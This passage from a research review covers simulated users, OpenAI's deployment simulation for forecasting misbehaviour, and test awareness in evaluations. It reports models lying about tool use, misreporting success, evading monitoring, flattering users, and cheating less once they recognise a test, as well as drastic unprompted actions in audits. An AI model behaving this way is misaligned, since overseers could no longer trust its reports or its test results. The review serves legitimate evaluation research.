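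|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Testing only with basic role-play would show almost no difference between an assistant trained with it and one trained with the trained simulator (88.5 and 88.7). With the second trained simulator, which was not used to train either assistant, their scores differed by almost 10 points. The 2005 travel-booking experiment found the same asymmetry between simple and more realistic simulators.

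The scores are less reliable as a measure of improvement. Training with basic role-play raised the assistant's score with the trained simulators by 12 points, but people saw no clear improvement. The judges in this test had also supplied the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to earn high scores from them in ways that people don't value. Testing with a new simulator can't reveal this unless the judges are new too.

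Other experiments found that the choice of simulated user in training matters. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a customer-service agent, one with a customer played by a 20-billion-parameter model and the other with a customer played by a 120-billion-parameter model. Midway through training, each copy did better than the other with its own customer, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. The test had only 34 tasks with three attempts each, so these leads amount to about four and nine conversations. Phan and colleagues compared agents trained with their own simulator to agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Across eight environments, the agents trained with the researchers' simulator did better with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. But all nine were models, so the result doesn't show that people would notice a difference.

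### Role-played users that helped

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant with a role-played user and found clear benefits for people. Suh and colleagues took their instructions for basic role-play from this project, so the wording of those instructions can't explain why the two studies' results differ.

CollabLLM judges an answer by what happens after it. For each candidate answer, GPT-4o mini plays the user and the conversation continues for up to two more exchanges. The system samples three such continuations and averages their rewards:

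reward = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity.

For a document, task success is the similarity between the assistant's draft and a target article. The second term penalises long conversations, λ sets the strength of that penalty, and a judge model scores interactivity. A good question about the intended readers scores nothing for task success at first, because it contains no draft. It can still receive a high reward if the user's reply improves the next draft.

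In the test with people, 201 Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a document with the original model, the same model instructed to be proactive, or CollabLLM. Conversations lasted at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, but one worker complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it".

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also had success with role-play. They started with detailed descriptions of images, removed some details and rewrote the rest as short requests. The role-played user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered:

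recovered share = Σ wᵢ · χᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the importance of missing detail i, and χᵢ is 1 if the assistant's final description contains it and 0 if not. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match reference images more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that these projects needed less from the role-played user. In the image experiment, that user only had to answer questions about a fixed description, which a model can do without sounding like a person. The reward didn't depend on its mood or patience with a bad answer. The human participants also had a definite image to match, so their situation resembled the simulator's. Someone with only a vague idea of the picture they want might find the same questions harder to answer.

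CollabLLM's simulated user was less restricted, but it could see the target document, and the reward compared the assistant's work with that document. Suh and colleagues gave the simulator only a general goal and rewarded overall helpfulness. An assistant could probably raise its helpfulness score by writing longer, tidier answers, even if it didn't understand the user any better.

CollabLLM also learned from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which wrote the assistant's answers in the conversations used for the first stage of training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from those answers rather than from practice with a simulated user. The human study can't separate the two effects because none of its three assistants had learned from GPT-4o without simulated conversations.

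The two studies also asked people for different judgements. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout, so they could benefit later from a question it asked early on. In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants compared single answers, and the assistants continued from the one they picked. Comparing single answers is a sensitive way to detect small differences in quality, but a question whose value only becomes clear two turns later gets less credit.

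The studies show that training with role-played users can help people, but they don't show that it works as well as training with a realistic simulator. Wu and colleagues didn't train a version of CollabLLM with a simulator that had learned from real users. A direct test would use their reward to train one assistant with each kind of simulator, then have people use both assistants.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

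*PRISM-X* used simulated users to test its models, not to train them. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that PRISM participants had given in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned each person's preferences. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to compare these versions with the original model and with models given a written description of the participant. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment playing each person, using a profile that included their own account of their values.

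People liked the personalised version best, followed by the version trained on everyone's ratings, the original and the models given a description. On average, GPT-4o ranked them in the same order. But its first choice matched the choice of the person it was simulating only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The match rate rose to 40.1% when GPT-4o read the person's real conversations instead of holding its own. People's ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so their inconsistency explains only some of the error.

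The average can be right because many individual errors cancel out. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias favoured no model overall. GPT-4o also shared people's preference for longer answers, and the two fine-tuned versions wrote the longest ones, which could explain part of the agreement. Agreement on the order of just four models is also limited evidence that GPT-4o would rank others correctly.

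Errors like these don't necessarily cancel out in training. If a simulated user consistently prefers something that people don't, the assistant will learn to provide it because doing so raises its reward. Personalised training is especially vulnerable, since it depends on the individual preferences that GPT-4o mostly got wrong.

An assistant would also learn different things from conversations with simulated users than from conversations with people. As a simulated user, GPT-4o tended to bring up general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only people raised abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model judge gave simulated users 3.41 for flattery and people 1.18. When a person became more flattering, the assistant's next answer tended to be more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, the next answer tended to be less flattering. An assistant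 trained with simulated users would therefore get little practice at resisting the mutual flattery that can develop with people.

Real users' ratings carry a similar risk. The versions fine-tuned on those ratings were more sycophantic than the other models, and participants tended to prefer sycophantic answers even when length was held constant.

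## Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

A developer with enough chat logs can test a new model without simulated users. OpenAI introduced a method for this, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. The developer takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. If the conversations are a fair sample of current use, the share of bad replacements forecasts how often the new model will misbehave after release. The developer can later check the forecast against real use.

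### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps. In an invented example, a user asks the older model when the last train leaves, gets an answer and replies "are you sure? check online".

1. OpenAI draws user turns at random from recent conversations with the older model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest. Here, the prefix ends with "check online".
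2. The new model writes the next answer. Suppose it claims to have checked the timetable but never opened a website.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A model judge with fixed instructions labels the answers for each known kind of misbehaviour. The answer about the train counts as lying about tools. The share of answers with that label is the forecast.
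5. After the release, the same judge labels a sample of the new model's real conversations, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

The researchers express the error as a factor,

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast),

so a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 is wrong by a factor of 2 whether the true rate is 5 or 20. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to claiming to have finished a task.

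The user's messages are real, so they aren't too polite or too clear, as a simulator's are. However, the user was replying to the older model and might have answered the new one differently. OpenAI would need a simulated user to continue beyond a single answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### Random requests compared with selected ones

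Williams and colleagues compared the method with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real requests selected for past failures, to see which better predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall after a release.

The researchers could make this comparison for nine categories in each of three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed by less, deployment simulation was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9, which is not much better than guessing.

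Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Counting a tie as a miss is fair because a tie gives no warning. Without the ties, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10, so simulation's lead is much smaller.

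Selected prompts can also show the right direction of a change but exaggerate its size. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to the prompts about hate fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the real rate fell by only about half, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 answers.

Both methods use messages from real people, so the comparison measures the effect of selecting requests based on past failures. It can't show whether requests invented by annotators or models would have predicted misbehaviour better or worse.

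### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers made the forecasts for the two earlier releases in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, improved their software afterwards and registered new ones before looking at the real results. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error (factor) |
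|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast a slight fall in answers that encourage emotional reliance, but these became two and a half times as common. Reliance may be especially hard to forecast from a single answer if it develops over many turns with the new model.

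Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. To compare them, the researchers used the loss

loss = −[k · log p + (1 − k) · log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and k the real one. The loss is smallest when the two are equal. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the no-change forecast, a difference well within chance. Common misbehaviour dominates this average. The gain from the good forecast for lying about tools almost exactly cancelled the loss from the bad one for fabricated facts.

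Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in the categories that mattered most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of these 11 categories, and in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting categories this way favours simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly where rates changed. A developer also doesn't know before a release which categories will change that much.

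OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a modest median error, a factor of 1.5, across the GPT-5 releases. Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that repeated the old rates would probably correlate well.

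### Where the largest errors came from

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. Any remaining error then had to come from the testing software rather than from a change in what users asked.

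Most of the largest errors came from the software. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 therefore mattered less than technical differences. But these models were released only months apart, and a new product could cause a much larger change in what people ask. Older logs might also be less useful. A single model's misbehaviour rate often varied more from week to week than it changed between releases, though OpenAI had also adjusted the models' instructions during that time.

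The production system is hardest to copy when the model is an agent, because one coding task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. An unreleased model can't safely repeat them on live systems, so OpenAI had another model simulate the computer's responses. A judge model compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. OpenAI has since used simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

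OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least 10 times. A kind with a rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The main evidence for the assumption about detection is that a retrospective audit found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was relatively common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, which can target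 rarer failures.

### Recognising a test

Another possible advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering, looking for statements that it was in an alignment test and for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

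| Conversations | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

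Two other traditional tests scored 98.9% and 99.5% in the first column. The 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group. About 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations came from that test, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those 6,000. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the other 14 tests.

The similarity between real use and simulated deployment is unsurprising, because GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own conversations and only the last answer was new. The result still shows that regenerating that answer left few detectable traces.

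GPT-5.2's near-perfect detection of traditional tests is weak evidence about simulated users. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A contest problem has no simulated user whose behaviour could reveal that it is a test. The model's mistakes fit this explanation, since many of the real conversations it classed as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

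### How much does an unnatural user add?

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released as open source, is better suited to this question because its users are entirely synthetic. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how an audit starts from a short text, such as a paragraph about flattering someone in a manic episode. An auditor model then invents the user, writes the assistant's instructions, holds a conversation over several turns, and simulates the results of any tools the assistant uses. A judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

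Researchers distinguish two kinds of clue that can give away such an audit. Some, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, are part of the task, and removing them would change what the audit tests. Others come from the environment and can be avoided. Anthropic's examples are implausible user behaviour, inconsistent tool responses and obvious traps. To separate the two kinds, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used real tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given to the coding agent Claude Code.

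Researchers usually measure realism by asking a judge model to pick the more realistic of two conversations, one from an audit and one from real use. If the judge can't tell them apart, it picks the audit 50% of the time. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make every message and tool response from the auditor more realistic. The auditor wrote four versions of each, a copy of the tested model criticised each version twice, and the most realistic version went into the conversation. This raised how often the judge picked the audit from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

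Part of the gain may come from learning what the judge rates highly, because copies of the same model gave the feedback, chose the best version and judged the result. But models also made fewer mentions of being tested, and two other models scored that measure.

More realistic audits also found different misbehaviour, since an unnatural user can hide some failures and provoke others. In ordinary audits, the simulated user tended to announce a harmful aim, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In realistic ones, the user was more believable and placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and the model went along more often. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 also gave in more to a sympathetic user who pushed back once. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, partly because the realistic audits no longer contained the blunt orders and documented wrongdoing that had provoked drastic actions, such as emailing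 a regulator.

In coding audits, researchers in an Anthropic programme raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. The rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. These materials improved the setting but not the user's manner, so much of the artificiality must have come from the setting. None of these experiments changed only the user's messages, so they don't show how much an unnatural user contributes.

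The win rate also reflects differences other than the user's behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared audits of up to 30 turns about troubling situations with WildChat conversations, which are mostly short and ordinary. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a cleaner design. Each audit continues a real session, and the researchers measure the realism of both the original session and the continuation. Any drop in realism comes from the audit. A third of the real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify a session as an audit.

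### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models acting as agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

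Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect information about this moved success in opposite directions. Models that often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. Apparently, an artificial scenario can mislead a model about what people want from it and make it look less safe than it is in real use.

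A newer model may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so the finding is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

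A good test result proves little if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Transformer reports that Apollo, a company that tests models for scheming, said GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how often the model recognised the tests.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Only developers have recent private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could make forecasts from the public WildChat log. They had three models write a new final answer for 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

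These are good results for conversations that were two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 3% of the conversations they sampled were a single greeting and about 67% had at most two user messages. WildChat conversations still led GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use, although the older models in the log couldn't have shown this behaviour.

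Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can show, for example, that the model knew a claim was false. Without that reasoning, the average error in forecasting misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is much weaker for forecasting misbehaviour in agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories connected with such work, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work. The unadjusted errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. This ratio probably reflects a few categories with almost no cases in WildChat, since the average errors are far smaller. WildChat is weaker here because its users were chatting, and their conversations rarely contain the long tasks and tools that lead to these failures.

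Newer public data may help outsiders forecast misbehaviour. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, drawn from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff and systems. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. A developer would have to compare such data with private records, as OpenAI did with WildChat, before outsiders could rely on it for forecasts.

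### Real and invented users, almost the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll found that tests with real and invented users rank models in nearly the same order, which suggests that realistic requests are not essential for comparing models. They collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which uses invented users. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order.

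Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. WildChat may capture a general tendency to behave safely that also shows in the severe situations Petri generates. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about the rare, dangerous behaviour Petri was built to find. They don't know which is right.

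The two sets of scores may also agree for a simpler reason, which is that both improved over time. If newer models are better behaved in most respects, even tests of quite different things would rank them similarly. A stricter comparison would use models released at about the same time.

The data also have weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer some models' names from their release dates. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat answers and may have favoured those from OpenAI models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share that preference.

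The result is still evidence that tests with invented users can be useful. As in SimulatorArena, the ranking can be right even when the users aren't realistic, although a Petri score doesn't show how often misbehaviour occurs in real use.

### A test that real users passed

Testing with real people can also miss misbehaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, reports that offline tests had generally looked good and that the small share of real users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

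These users had real needs and wrote real requests, so an unrealistic simulator can't explain the failure. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, as PRISM participants did. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the favourable results. Deployment simulation would not necessarily have caught the sycophancy either, because its 20 categories include reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance but not ordinary flattery. Only the open-ended audit could have found it.
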